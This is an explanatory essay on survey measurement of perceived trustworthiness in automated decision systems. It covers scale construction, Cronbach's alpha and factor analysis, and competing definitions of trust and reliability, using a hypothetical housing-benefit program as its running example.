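# Perceived trustworthiness of automated decision systems: reliability, integrity and how surveys measure them

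## What is measured, and how a questionnaire measures it

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people or cases with little or no human judgement in each case. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, employers to rank candidates, and public offices to grant or refuse benefits. Survey researchers ask the people affected, who seldom see how the software works, whether they find it trustworthy. Some definitions divide perceived trustworthiness into confidence in a system's reliability (it works as expected, every time) and confidence in its integrity (it keeps to principles one accepts, such as honesty and fairness). These beliefs are distinct in theory, but finding out whether respondents also distinguish them takes a questionnaire, which can introduce errors of its own.

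A city office might use software to decide who receives housing benefit. An applicant enters her income, rent and household size, and the software grants or refuses the benefit. A clerk opens the file only if the applicant appeals.

### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Suppose the software misreads irregular earnings and wrongly refuses one self-employed applicant in twenty. That error rate is part of the software's actual trustworthiness, the qualities it really has, whether or not anybody has noticed them. An auditor could estimate the rate from a few thousand files, but an applicant cannot, because she sees only one decision. She relies on whatever signs she can find, perhaps the wording of the letter or a neighbour's story, to form a belief about whether the software works and whether it treats people fairly. Researchers call that belief perceived trustworthiness. *Trust, distrust,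 and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a review of studies of user trust, makes the same distinction, explaining that users cannot observe actual trustworthiness directly and so estimate it from cues.

Trust is a further step, the applicant's willingness to depend on the software when something could go wrong and a month's rent is at stake. Researchers define trust in several competing ways, but most treat it as an attitude. Reliance is behaviour, and the applicant relies on the software when she acts on its output or lets it decide. She might apply online when she could have seen a clerk, or accept a refusal without appealing.

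Trustworthiness, trust and reliance do not always occur together. According to *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023), a system's trustworthiness influences trust but does not determine it, and people often trust an untrustworthy model. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) adds that people may say they trust a system and then behave as if they did not. People may also rely on a system they distrust. An applicant may accept the software's refusal only because an appeal takes months and the office offers no other route. If her neighbour accepts a refusal because she thinks it is correct, an observer would record the same act for both. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* therefore warns against treating reliance as trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) state in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that a study measuring only reliance does not measure trust.

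More trust is not always better. Scharowski and colleagues, using a term from research on automation, call trust calibrated when it matches the system's actual trustworthiness. People who trust a system too much misuse it, and people who trust a good system too little leave it unused. A self-employed applicant who trusts the benefit software too much accepts a wrong refusal and loses money the city owes her.

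A questionnaire can measure perceived trustworthiness and trust, but little else. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts existing measures by what they capture. Researchers measure perceived trustworthiness through self-report, trust through self-report or bodily signals such as brain activity, and trusting behaviour by watching what people do. Assessing actual trustworthiness requires examining the system itself, however many people are surveyed. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that many self-report tools combine questions about trust as an attitude with questions about trust as an intention. The name of a scale is therefore a poor guide to what a survey measured, and one has to read the items to find out.

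### From a definition to a score

Psychologists treat trust, like anxiety or extraversion, as a latent variable, something they can't observe directly and must infer from people's answers. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (Stefana, Damiani and colleagues, 2025), a guide to building questionnaires, advises researchers to write an explicit definition before they write the items (the individual questions or statements), because a vague definition lets the questions drift into neighbouring subjects. For the housing office, the definition might be that perceived reliability is the applicant's belief that the software works properly and consistently. "The software processes applications without errors" fits this definition, but "I like using the software" does not, although people who agree with one will quite possibly agree with the other.

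Researchers write more items than they need. Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018), in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, recommend a first pool at least twice as long as the final scale, and Stefana and colleagues recommend one three to four times as long. Experts remove items that don't fit the definition. Then five to fifteen people from the target population, the range given in both guides, explain how they understood each statement. This catches misreadings that experts might miss, such as an applicant taking "the software is consistent" to mean that it has refused her twice.

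Respondents must have the information they need to answer an item accurately, a condition that Boateng and colleagues take from the survey methodologist Fowler. This condition is especially important in surveys about automated decisions. An applicant knows only her own case, so the item "The software treats similar applicants alike" fails the condition if the researcher reads her answer as a report on the software. Her answer is still good evidence of what she believes.

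Respondents usually rate each statement on a scale of five or seven points, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Scales with only two or three points give less consistent measurements, and the gain from adding points levels off after seven, according to work by Krosnick and Presser that Boateng and colleagues summarise. For some statements, agreement indicates low trustworthiness, so researchers reverse the answers before scoring. The supplementary materials for *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, which reprint many trust questionnaires, mark "The system is deceptive" as one of these. On a seven-point scale the reversed answer is eight minus the original, so a 2 becomes a 6. The score is then the sum or the mean of the answers. An applicant who answers 6, 5 and 7 has a mean score of 6. Analysts can also give more weight to the items that reflect the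 underlying quality more strongly, though this generally makes little difference.

Asking three questions is better than asking one because every wording has quirks. A respondent may stumble over "properly" in one statement and have no trouble with the next, and averaging over several items partly cancels these quirks. Yet single questions remain common in research on trust in AI, as do scales that a team wrote for one study. Scharowski and colleagues object to both because they usually lack any thorough check of their quality and the results are hard to compare across studies. This matters because questionnaires are so widely used. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI this way.

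### Two meanings of "reliability"

Specialists in measurement call a questionnaire reliable if it gives consistent results when researchers repeat the measurement under identical conditions. An item from Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor's scale of trust in computers, which the same supplementary materials reprint, applies nearly the same definition to software: "The system responds the same way under the same conditions at different times."

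"Reliability" can describe either a questionnaire or the system it asks about. Scharowski and colleagues, for example, report the "reliability" of a set of trust items, one of which asks whether the AI is reliable. How reliable a questionnaire is doesn't depend on how reliable the system is. From here on, "reliability" refers only to the system. For questionnaires, the terms are "internal consistency", meaning how closely the answers to the items go together, and "stability", meaning that the same people give similar answers when they fill in the questionnaire again later.

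### Internal consistency

If several statements draw on one belief, people who agree strongly with one of them should agree strongly with the others. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, which puts all items on the same footing by giving their answers equal spread, the formula in TIBCO's *Reliability and Item Analysis*, a software manual, is

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

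where k is the number of items and r is the mean correlation between pairs of items. (At a correlation of 0, a high answer to one item gives no hint of a high answer to the other; at 1, the answers rise and fall in lockstep.)

The formula for alpha follows from the variance of the sum of k standardised items. Each of the k items contributes 1 to this variance, and each of the k(k − 1) pairs of different items contributes r on average, so the total is k + k(k − 1)r. If every contribution, including those from single items, consisted only of what the items share, the total would be k²r. Alpha is k²r divided by the actual total, and cancelling a k gives the formula above.

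Stefana and colleagues rate a scale reliability of .70 as adequate, .80 as good and .90 as excellent. Three items with a mean correlation of .70 give a reliability of 2.1 / 2.4 = .875, and six items with the same mean correlation give 4.2 / 4.5 = .933. Adding items can therefore move a scale from good to excellent even if the items themselves are no better.

A researcher can get a high alpha by asking the same question in different words. Most people will give almost the same answer to "The software works properly", "The software functions properly" and "The software operates as it should", so the combined score will contain little more information than the answer to one of them. The University of Virginia Library's *Using and Interpreting Cronbach's Alpha* treats values above .95 as a sign of possible redundancy. Stefana and colleagues recommend aiming for a mean correlation between items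 of .15 to .50, towards the top of that range for a narrow quality, rather than for a high alpha. By that standard, the seven trust items that Scharowski and colleagues tested look repetitive, because their alpha of .94 implies a mean correlation of about .69.

The number of items also complicates comparisons of alpha between scales. Cortina (1993) points out in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?* that a three-item scale needs a mean correlation of .57 between items to reach an alpha of .80, while a ten-item scale needs only .28.

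A high alpha does not show that the items measure one thing, which is a worse problem for anyone who wants to separate reliability from integrity. Suppose the city's survey has three items on whether the software works and three on whether the office is honest, and the two beliefs are unrelated. Items on the same belief correlate at .70 and items on different beliefs at 0. Of the fifteen pairs, six correlate at .70 and nine at 0, so the mean correlation is .28 and alpha is 1.68 / 2.40 = .70, high enough for the mixture to pass as an adequate scale. Alpha is even higher for longer mixtures, as these values from Cortina show; r is the mean correlation among items on the same quality.

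| Number of items | One quality, r = .30 | One quality, r = .70 | Two unrelated qualities, r = .30 | Two unrelated qualities, r = .70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | .72 | .93 | .45 | .70 |
| 12 | .84 | .96 | .65 | .85 |
| 18 | .88 | .98 | .75 | .90 |

In an example from the manual of the statistics program Stata, eight rather arbitrarily chosen features of 1978 cars, including price, headroom, weight and length, have a mean correlation of .53 and an alpha of .90. Cortina concludes that a test with a good alpha measures something consistently, but what it measures remains unknown.

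Alpha makes sense only for items that reflect a common quality. An auditor's checklist for the benefit software might combine its error rate, its downtime and the share of its refusals overturned on appeal. Stefana and colleagues would call that an index. Each entry contributes different information, so the entries need not correlate and a low alpha would not be a defect.

Alpha also matches the true figure only under conditions that *Thinking thrice about sum scores* lists: one underlying quality, errors that do not correlate between items, a linear relation between the items and the quality, and items that all reflect the quality equally strongly. Equal strength is rare in practice. McDonald's omega does without it. Omega starts from each item's loading, λ, which for a standardised item on a single-quality scale is simply the correlation between the item and the quality behind it. *Best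 Alternatives to Cronbach's Alpha Reliability in Realistic Conditions* gives the formula:

omega = (sum of λ)² / [(sum of λ)² + sum of (1 − λ²)]

With loadings of .90, .80 and .50, omega is 4.84 / 6.14 = .79 and standardised alpha is .77. The two are equal when the loadings are equal. The gap is often this small, so the choice between them matters less than how many qualities the items reflect. *Measures of public attitudes towards science*, a 2026 review, found that 88% of the scales it covered were reported with a figure of this kind, most commonly alpha.

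### Factor analysis

To find out how many qualities lie behind a set of answers, researchers look at the correlations among all the items, which the mean doesn't show. In the imaginary housing survey, answers to the software items correlate with one another, and so do answers to the honesty items, but the two groups are uncorrelated. An analyst would infer two factors, which are unobserved qualities that make the answers to certain items rise and fall together. Real answers don't separate so neatly, because an applicant who thinks the software works may well think better of the office too.

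Exploratory factor analysis looks for a small number of factors that would reproduce the correlations among the answers, without specifying in advance which items belong to which factor. It estimates a loading for every item on every factor. To decide how many factors to keep, analysts often run the same procedure on random data and retain only the factors that explain more variance than the corresponding factors in the random data. They also drop items with low loadings. An item with a loading below .30 shares less than 9% of its variance (.30 squared) with the factor, and Boateng and colleagues repeat the common advice to keep items that load at .40 or above. Items that load on two factors make it harder to get two separate scores. "I can depend on this office's decisions" could easily be one of them, because it might refer to working software or to honest officials.

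Stefana and colleagues describe exploratory factor analysis as a way of generating hypotheses. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher tests a hypothesis by stating in advance which items belong to which factor and setting all other loadings to zero. The model then implies a correlation for each pair of items. Two items with loadings of .80 on the same factor should correlate at .80 × .80 = .64. If they belong to different factors that correlate at .50, they should correlate at .32. The software estimates the loadings and factor correlations that bring the implied correlations as close as possible to the observed ones, and the remaining difference is the misfit. Ideally, the researcher tests the model on a new sample, because a model derived from one set of answers will naturally fit those answers.

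Researchers usually summarise the misfit in three indices:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) expresses how much better the model does than a baseline in which no item has anything to do with any other. The usual requirement is .95 or more.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is a measure of misfit per degree of freedom, so that a model cannot look good merely by having many adjustable parts. It should be .06 or less.
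- The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the one the model implies. It should be .08 or less.

Fit indices can give conflicting results for the same model. Scharowski and colleagues tested two models of a twelve-item trust questionnaire. The better one had an acceptable CFI (.952) and SRMR (.051), but its RMSEA (.103) was clearly too high.

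Researchers still disagree about how seriously to take the thresholds. They come from simulations by Hu and Bentler, who generated artificial data from a model with three factors and five items per factor, and applied researchers have used them for questionnaires with other structures. Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, object that the indices also depend on the sample size, the number of items and how answers are spread over the rating scale. By RMSEA and SRMR, a wrong model tends to look worse when the items have strong loadings, so items with weak loadings can help a wrong model meet the thresholds.

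Newer methods, such as the one in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*, derive thresholds from simulations of the particular model under test, and these thresholds can be much stricter. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* calculated tailored thresholds for 34 models from the literature. Under one method, 18% of the models it evaluated passed on CFI and none on RMSEA; under another, 14% passed on each. A bare statement that a trust scale "showed good fit" is therefore weak evidence. Comparing a one-factor model with a two-factor model probably gives stronger evidence, since both are fitted to the same sample's answers to the same items.

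### Validity

A scale can pass all of these checks and still lack validity, the extent to which it measures the quality its makers built it to measure. For example, six statements about how modern the benefit software looks might have an acceptable alpha and clearly form a single factor, but they would not measure perceived reliability, even if a researcher gave the scale that name.

Evidence of convergent validity comes from correlating a scale's scores with other measures of the same quality or a closely related one. If the city writes a new scale of perceived reliability, its scores should correlate well with those from an established scale. Discriminant validity requires that a scale's scores be distinct from measures of other qualities. Scores for perceived reliability and perceived integrity should not correlate so strongly that either could replace the other, and researchers have numerical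 tests for how strong is too strong. Criterion validity concerns how well scores relate to something outside the questionnaire, measured at the time of the survey or later, such as which applicants go on to appeal.

Scharowski and colleagues created their own criterion for checking trust scores. In an online experiment with 1,485 participants, some watched a chatbot answer simple questions correctly and others watched one get them wrong (it claimed, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5000). Mean trust was 4.57 out of 7 for the accurate chatbot and 2.00 for the other. That counts as criterion evidence, but the test was easy to pass, because a questionnaire that measured only general approval would probably have passed it too. Stricter criteria are hard to find. Boateng and colleagues warn that a scale may have no gold standard to compare it with. For trust, the obvious candidate is reliance,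 but an applicant who has no other way to get her benefit will rely on the software whatever she thinks of it.

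## How information systems research defines trust

Researchers have defined trust in many ways. McKnight and Chervany (2000), in *What is Trust?*, looked the word up in three unabridged dictionaries and found 17 meanings on average, compared with about five for "cooperation", "confidence" and "predictable". They then collected 65 articles and books that defined trust, and found it described as a disposition, a belief, an attitude, an intention, a behaviour and a feature of social structure. They attribute this variety partly to research teams narrowly defining the one kind of trust they need for a study and calling it "trust".

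Information systems research, which studies how people and organisations use computer systems, took many of its ideas about trust from marketing, management and the study of automation. Influential definitions from these fields differ on what trust is, and the difference affects which questionnaire items count as measuring it.

### Confidence, willingness or attitude

In marketing, Robert Morgan and Shelby Hunt wrote in 1994 that trust exists "when one party has confidence in an exchange partner's reliability and integrity". An exchange partner is anyone the party does business with, such as a supplier. Under this definition, trust is only what one party thinks of the other. QUT's *Definitions of Trust*, a university teaching text, lists it with thirteen other definitions.

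An earlier marketing definition, by Moorman and colleagues, required both confidence in a partner and a willingness to rely on them. Cater writes in *Trust and Commitment in Professional Service Marketing Relationships in Business-to-Business Markets* that Morgan and Hunt left out the willingness because they thought it added nothing. A firm that is confident in a supplier will presumably also be willing to rely on it, but this is less obvious when one mistake can be ruinous. A self-employed applicant may believe that the benefit software gets nineteen cases in twenty right and that the office is honest, and still want a clerk to decide because a mistake in her case could ruin her.

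In management research, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, and it holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so trust in this sense is a willingness to take a risk.

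Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation, predictability and confidence. Cooperation, like reliance, can occur without trust, for instance when a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Predictability isn't enough for trust either, since a boss who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, but nobody will risk bringing him bad news. They take the distinction between trust and confidence from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Someone who leaves the house each morning without a weapon, never having considered taking one, is confident, whereas trust involves seeing the alternatives and the possible disappointment and going ahead anyway. By this distinction, Morgan and Hunt's "confidence" leaves out the recognition of risk that Mayer and colleagues consider essential.

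In Mayer's model, willingness depends partly on a person's general propensity to trust others and partly on three beliefs about the particular party:

- Ability is the set of skills that gives the party influence in some specific domain.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the party seems to want to do good to the person who trusts it, apart from any profit motive.
- Integrity is the party's perceived adherence to principles that the person finds acceptable.

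Mayer and colleagues state that ability, benevolence and integrity are "not trust per se". They make a party trustworthy, and each can vary independently of the others. For example, a potential mentor may have integrity but know too little about the company to help a junior employee. Another may have both integrity and ability but no attachment to the employee, who then hesitates to admit a mistake to him.

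The third definition comes from research on pilots, ship crews and plant operators, who must decide when to let a machine take over. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, held in situations of uncertainty and vulnerability, that an agent will help a person reach their goals. The agent may be a person or an automated system. Lee and See name three bases for this attitude. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how it works, that is, whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended. Lee and See match these to Mayer's ability, integrity and benevolence, in that order.

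To compare the competing definitions, Lee and See borrow a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In these terms, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while Mayer defines it as an intention. Morgan and Hunt define it as confidence in a partner's qualities, which seems closest to a belief, although McKnight and Chervany count confidence as an attitude before merging attitudes and beliefs into one category. Lee and See prefer to define trust as an attitude because other factors also affect intentions and behaviour. For example, an operator's workload or self-confidence can change what he intends to do without changing his opinion of the automation.

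Their definition fits an operator better than it fits a person the system makes decisions about. A pilot switches on the autopilot to achieve his own goal, a safe flight. A benefit applicant didn't choose the software, and the city may have bought it to save money or catch fraud. Whether the software will help her achieve her goals depends on both how well it works and whose goals it serves.

### Part of trust or a cause of it

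Suppose the city's survey includes the item "This office keeps its promises". Under Morgan and Hunt's definition, the applicant's answer measures part of her trust, because that definition includes integrity. Under Mayer's definition, the same answer measures trustworthiness, which is a cause of trust but may not produce it, so the researcher needs further items to find out whether the applicant is willing to be vulnerable.

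Cater's survey puts both kinds of item under one heading. She interviewed 150 Slovenian companies by telephone about the agencies that did their market research. Six of her eight trust items concern the agency's qualities, such as its expertise, honesty and whether it keeps its promises. The other two ask whether the client would be willing to let the researcher make important decisions or work unmonitored. In an exploratory factor analysis, all eight items loaded on one factor, which Cater calls trust. The two willingness items had the lowest means, 5.56 and 5.61 out of 7, while the others ranged from 5.72 to 6.35. Cater suggests that clients may not have been fully convinced of the agencies' benevolence. Someone using Mayer's definitions could also say that clients rated the agencies' trustworthiness slightly higher than their own willingness to trust them. The differences are small, but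 combining the items into a single trust score would hide them.

Other researchers distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Gefen (2002), in *Reflections on the dimensions of trust and trustworthiness among online consumers*, includes integrity, benevolence and ability in a scale of trustworthiness and treats overall trust in an online vendor separately. Respondents may not distinguish the two as clearly. Confirmatory factor analyses in *The dimensionality of trust relevant constructs in four institutional domains* showed low discriminant validity between items on positive trust attitudes and those on positive trustworthiness.

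The choice of definition also changes what a correlation means. A strong correlation between perceived integrity and trust is a finding about people if integrity causes trust, but much of it results from how the score is calculated if integrity makes up half of the trust score. For example, if standardised scores for perceived reliability and perceived integrity are uncorrelated and trust is defined as their sum, the sum has a variance of 2 and integrity correlates with it at 1/√2, or about .71.

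*Consumer Trust*, a meta-analysis of 549 studies by Khamitov, Rajavi and colleagues, uses reliability and integrity both to define trust and to classify its causes. It defines consumer trust as confidence in the reliability and integrity of its target, much as Morgan and Hunt do. It then divides the causes of trust into integrity-based ones (attachment, ethical conduct and social responsibility, reputation) and reliability-based ones (marketing investments, perceived value, competence, perceived risk, perceived quality). The integrity-based causes have the stronger average association with trust, .43 against .35.

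A firm's reputation is different from a customer's belief in its integrity, so this isn't simply circular. Competence is harder to separate from the definition, because Khamitov and colleagues treat reliability, capability and ability as closely related labels. The comparison also depends on how factors are sorted into the reliability and integrity groups. Perceived quality, in the reliability group, has almost the same coefficient (.407) as attachment, in the integrity group (.408), and marketing investment (.256) is hardly a belief that a product works. The result is therefore weak evidence that people care more about a firm's honesty than about whether its products work.

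### From the web vendor to the software

Early information systems research on online shopping still treated trust as trust in a business. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003), in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, asked why customers return to an online vendor. They noted that customers deal with the vendor mainly through a website, so they considered trust in the vendor separately from the website's perceived technological attributes. Thakur and Summey (2007), in *e-Trust*, likewise described a trustworthy company as reliable and of high integrity, and associated it with consistency, competence, honesty, fairness and benevolence.

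Meanwhile, other researchers were applying the vocabulary of trust in people to the software. McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, cite work that used ability, benevolence and integrity to study trust in websites and in online recommendation agents, programs that advise shoppers on what to buy. But they saw this software as acting for someone else, usually a vendor. They wrote that hardly anyone had studied trust in the features and performance of a particular technology.

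A person often depends on several parties at once. Van der Werff, Real and Lynn (2018), in *Individual Trust and the Internet*, give the example of buying groceries online, which may involve trusting the retailer, the people who pick and deliver the order, the payment system and the internet itself. The benefit applicant depends on the city office, whoever wrote the software and the software. Integrity is easy to define for the office, but people disagree about whether a program can have integrity or be trusted at all.

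### The objection that only people can be trusted

Friedman, Kahn and Howe (2000), in *Trust Online*, deny that anyone can trust a technology. Their argument starts from a definition by the moral philosopher Annette Baier and runs as follows:

1. To trust is to accept being vulnerable to another's ill will, or lack of good will, which is possible but which one does not expect.
2. Trust can therefore exist only between parties that are able to experience and extend good will, to feel vulnerable and to experience betrayal.
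3. These states depend on consciousness and agency.
4. Human beings have consciousness and agency. No technological artefact yet produced has them in any strict sense.
5. So "people trust people, not technology".

The argument depends mostly on the first premise, because the definition of trust already includes good will. The fourth premise is about the machines of 2000, and the word "yet" allows that later machines could be different.

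Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that people talk about trusting their brakes, or trusting that the sun will rise, but think this usage causes confusion. When a remote server fails and somebody loses data, the fault is technical. Calling it a violation of trust may lead people to seek a moral remedy, such as more good will, instead of a repair.

Friedman and colleagues also consider the subtler reply that, although perhaps nobody trusts a simple machine, a vast and changing system like the internet creates an atmosphere of trust or distrust and so takes part in the relationship. They agree that surroundings affect trust, but say this is because people look to their surroundings for signs of how vulnerable they are and how much good will others have.

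A case described by Friedman and colleagues shows how people who use software can be trusting the people behind it. Readers of Amazon's online book recommendations assumed that the company's staff had chosen the books, then learned that publishers sometimes paid for places. The recommendation system hadn't malfunctioned, but the readers had been wrong about the company's conduct, and Friedman and colleagues count this as a breach of trust.

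The same distinction applies to the housing office. If the software refuses a self-employed applicant because it misreads irregular earnings, somebody has to correct the program. If it refuses her because officials chose a rule they knew would exclude people like her, the officials are at fault, and a bug fix won't help. Her rating of the statement "I trust the software" could fall by the same amount in both cases.

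### Depending on a thing without a will

McKnight, Carter and Clay reject the first premise. They point out that many definitions of trust do not mention good will, and that perhaps the most basic dictionary meaning is to depend or rely on another. A pilot flying in poor visibility says that she trusts the radar. She relies on it, which makes her vulnerable to serious consequences if it fails, even though the radar has no will of its own.

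The appeal to ordinary speech adds little to the dispute because Friedman and colleagues had already answered it. McKnight and colleagues make a better argument from competence. They argue that a patient about to undergo brain surgery relies mainly on the surgeon's skill, because almost every doctor will try to operate well but not every doctor can. If belief in a surgeon's competence is a form of trust, then belief that a technology can do its job should also count as trust, since competence has little to do with moral agency.

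A defender of Friedman could answer that the patient can concentrate on the surgeon's skill only because she takes the surgeon's good will for granted, and that she would stop trusting a brilliant surgeon who wished her harm. McKnight and colleagues do establish that people depend on the qualities of technologies, and that they can be wrong about those qualities and lose something as a result. This justifies measuring such beliefs, but it doesn't show that "trust" means the same thing in "I trust the radar" as in "I trust my doctor".

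Mayer's definition may leave room for trust in software, because it applies to a party that the trusting person perceives to act "with volition", whether or not it does. Lee and See cite research by Reeves and Nass showing that people respond socially to technology. They also cite work in which dominant users tended to prefer software that said "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tended to prefer more tentative wording. An applicant who receives a letter beginning "We have decided" may well think that something with a will decided her case. Friedman and colleagues could call that belief a mistake, but a survey of perceived trustworthiness would still have to record it.

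### What replaces competence, benevolence and integrity

After arguing that people can trust technology, McKnight and colleagues define what that trust consists of. They begin by comparing a co-pilot with an autopilot. A captain who hands the controls to a co-pilot considers whether the co-pilot is willing to fly, but only capability matters with an autopilot. They therefore replace each trusting belief about a person with a belief about technology that doesn't assume it has a will or motives.

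| Belief about a person | Belief about a technology | What the user believes about the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Functionality | It has the capability or features to do what one needs done |
| Benevolence | Helpfulness | It provides adequate and responsive help |
| Integrity | Reliability | It will consistently operate properly |

Functionality is close in meaning to competence. Helpfulness is much further from benevolence, because it refers to features such as online help, which a company can provide without caring about anyone. The benefit software could have an excellent help page and still use rules designed to refuse as many people as possible.

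The third substitution matters most for anyone who wants to study reliability and integrity separately. McKnight and colleagues describe a person of integrity as someone who keeps commitments, tells the truth and acts consistently. A technology makes no commitments, they reason, but it can keep working as its designers intended. The substitution therefore keeps only the consistency part of integrity. Their comparison of definitions pairs reliability with predictability, the belief that one can forecast what a person will do, and omits integrity. They prefer the word "reliable", meaning free from glitches and downtime, because people apply it to technology more often than "predictable" or "consistent".

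Nine years earlier, McKnight and Chervany had made a different distinction. They sorted 98 mentions of trust-related characteristics in their 65 sources and separated integrity from predictability because only integrity carries a value judgement. They put "reliable" and "dependable" under integrity, since authors who applied those words to people generally meant them as praise. The two words account for 14 of the 26 mentions in that category. The later model still pairs "reliability" with integrity, but the word no longer carries a value judgement, since a reliable program may only run without crashing, whereas a reliable person keeps her word.

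Researchers outside McKnight's group also disagree about where reliability belongs. The management scholar Mishra named it as one of four dimensions of trust. When Mayer and colleagues fit his dimensions into their own scheme, they place reliability under integrity, while Lee and See place it under performance, their counterpart of ability. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) quotes a later definition of trust from the makers of a questionnaire about robots. That definition also puts reliability with ability under performance, and it puts integrity with honesty and benevolence under morality. A study that follows McKnight could therefore use "The system works consistently" to measure integrity, while one that follows Lee and See could use it to measure ability.

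Lee and See's counterpart to integrity is process, which also loses its moral content when applied to automation. Process in a person corresponds to acting consistently on acceptable principles, but in automation it depends on whether the operator can understand the algorithms and whether they seem capable of achieving the operator's goals. Van der Werff and colleagues, comparing the two models, ask whether anyone can judge the integrity of a party that has no agency. They observe that research on trust in technology has largely neglected value congruence, the match between one's own values and the other party's.

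For many technologies this is a minor loss. McKnight and colleagues use Microsoft Excel as an example of a specific technology, and a spreadsheet program has no rules about who deserves support. Software that decides benefit claims has such rules, even if people wrote them. It may apply an unfair rule to every applicant without malfunctioning, and an applicant who knew this could truthfully give it the highest ratings for functionality, helpfulness and reliability. A survey that measured only McKnight's three beliefs would not record her objection to the rule. The researcher would need to add items on integrity and decide whether to ask about the software or the office that uses it.

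### The rest of McKnight's model

The three beliefs are part of a larger model, and McKnight, Carter and colleagues later published tested measures for it in *Trust in a specific technology* (2011). The model separates several concepts that other researchers simply call trust. One is trusting intention, the willingness to depend on a specific technology when negative consequences are possible. This is close to Mayer's definition, with a technology in place of the other party. In the model, the three beliefs lead to this intention. The beliefs correspond roughly to Morgan and Hunt's confidence, so the model includes both definitions under different names.

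Propensity to trust technology is a person's general tendency to trust any device or program, and it has two parts. The first, faith in technology, is the assumption that most technologies work and provide the help one needs. The second, a trusting stance, means that a person finds it best to trust a new technology until they have a reason not to. Someone can take this stance without assuming that most technologies work or help. McKnight and Chervany met an employee who took the same stance toward people. She said she trusted a manager she had never met because she always trusted new people until they gave her a reason to stop.

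The model also includes beliefs about the circumstances in which people use a technology. Situational normality is the belief that things will go well because the setting is familiar. For technology, this means feeling comfortable with the general type of system. Van der Werff and colleagues give as an example cloud storage services whose folders look like those on the user's own computer. Structural assurance is the belief that things will go well because guarantees, contracts, support or other safeguards exist. McKnight and colleagues expect a person's propensity to trust technology to influence both of these beliefs and, partly through them, beliefs about the specific technology.

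For the benefit applicant, the right to appeal is a structural assurance. She may think that the software makes too many mistakes and still be willing to let it decide, because she knows that a clerk will reopen the file if she complains. She would then score low on items about her beliefs and high on items about her intention. Averaging the two would give a moderate trust score, which would reflect neither her low opinion of the software nor her strong willingness to use it.

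## Perceived reliability

Perceived reliability, which McKnight and colleagues substitute for integrity, is the belief that a system will consistently operate properly. "Consistently" means that the system behaves the same way from one occasion to the next, and "properly" means that what it does is right by some standard. McKnight and colleagues' standard is what the system's makers designed it to do, but an applicant who has been refused will probably care more about whether the decision was correct.

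The word "reliable" covers at least four ideas:

- Dependability: one can count on the system to do its job.
- Consistency: the system treats the same input the same way every time.
- Predictability: one can tell in advance what the system will do.
- Absence of failure: the system doesn't crash, stall or lose anything.

Consistency and predictability often go together, but not always. Benefit software may apply its rules with perfect consistency and still be unpredictable to an applicant who doesn't know them. Its failures can also be predictable, for example if it goes offline every Sunday night.

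### McKnight's six items

McKnight and colleagues tested their items on Oracle Developer, a set of tools for building database programs. To write the reliability items, they looked for synonyms of "consistent" and "predictable" and added two statements about the software not failing.

| Item | Strand |
|---|---|
| "I think Oracle Developer is a very reliable product." | None in particular; it names the whole quality |
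| "Oracle Developer is not going to fail me." | Absence of failure |
| "To me, Oracle Developer is extremely dependable." | Dependability |
| "Oracle Developer is a highly consistent piece of software." | Consistency |
| "Oracle Developer behaves in a predictable way." | Predictability |
| "Oracle Developer functions the same way each time I use it." | Consistency |

The last three items leave out "properly", so a respondent could agree strongly with all of them about a program that always gives the wrong answer. The item about failure is ambiguous, since software can fail someone by crashing or by letting her down. The dependability item is very similar to an item about important class assignments that McKnight and colleagues use to measure trusting intention, "I feel I can depend on Oracle Developer". They count the dependability item as a belief about the software and the other as a willingness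 to depend on it, but few students are likely to answer the two differently.

The respondents were students on systems development courses. All 172 took part, and 148 gave complete answers. Alpha for the six items was .95, which implies a mean correlation of about .76 between items. A mean this high rules out unrelated groups of items, but the items could still measure distinct, related qualities. For example, the mean would also be .76 if the items formed two groups of three, with correlations of .85 within each group and .70 between groups. The 2009 paper reports no factor analysis, so we cannot tell whether the students saw one quality or several closely related ones.

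### Reliability, competence and accuracy

Competence is the belief that a system can do the task at all. McKnight's items for functionality, the technological counterpart of competence, include "Oracle Developer has the features required for my task." Accuracy is the share of a system's decisions that are correct. The benefit software could be competent but unreliable if it handled the most complicated households correctly when it was running but went down twice a week.

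Suppose the software always takes a self-employed applicant's best month as her usual income. This mistake is consistent, and an adviser who has noticed the pattern can predict the result. Whether the software operates "properly" depends on the standard. If the programmers wrote the rule that way, the software is working as designed, but the design is wrong. A salaried applicant could truthfully give it the highest rating on all six of McKnight's items, while a self-employed applicant would have to disagree with the item that it is not going to fail her.

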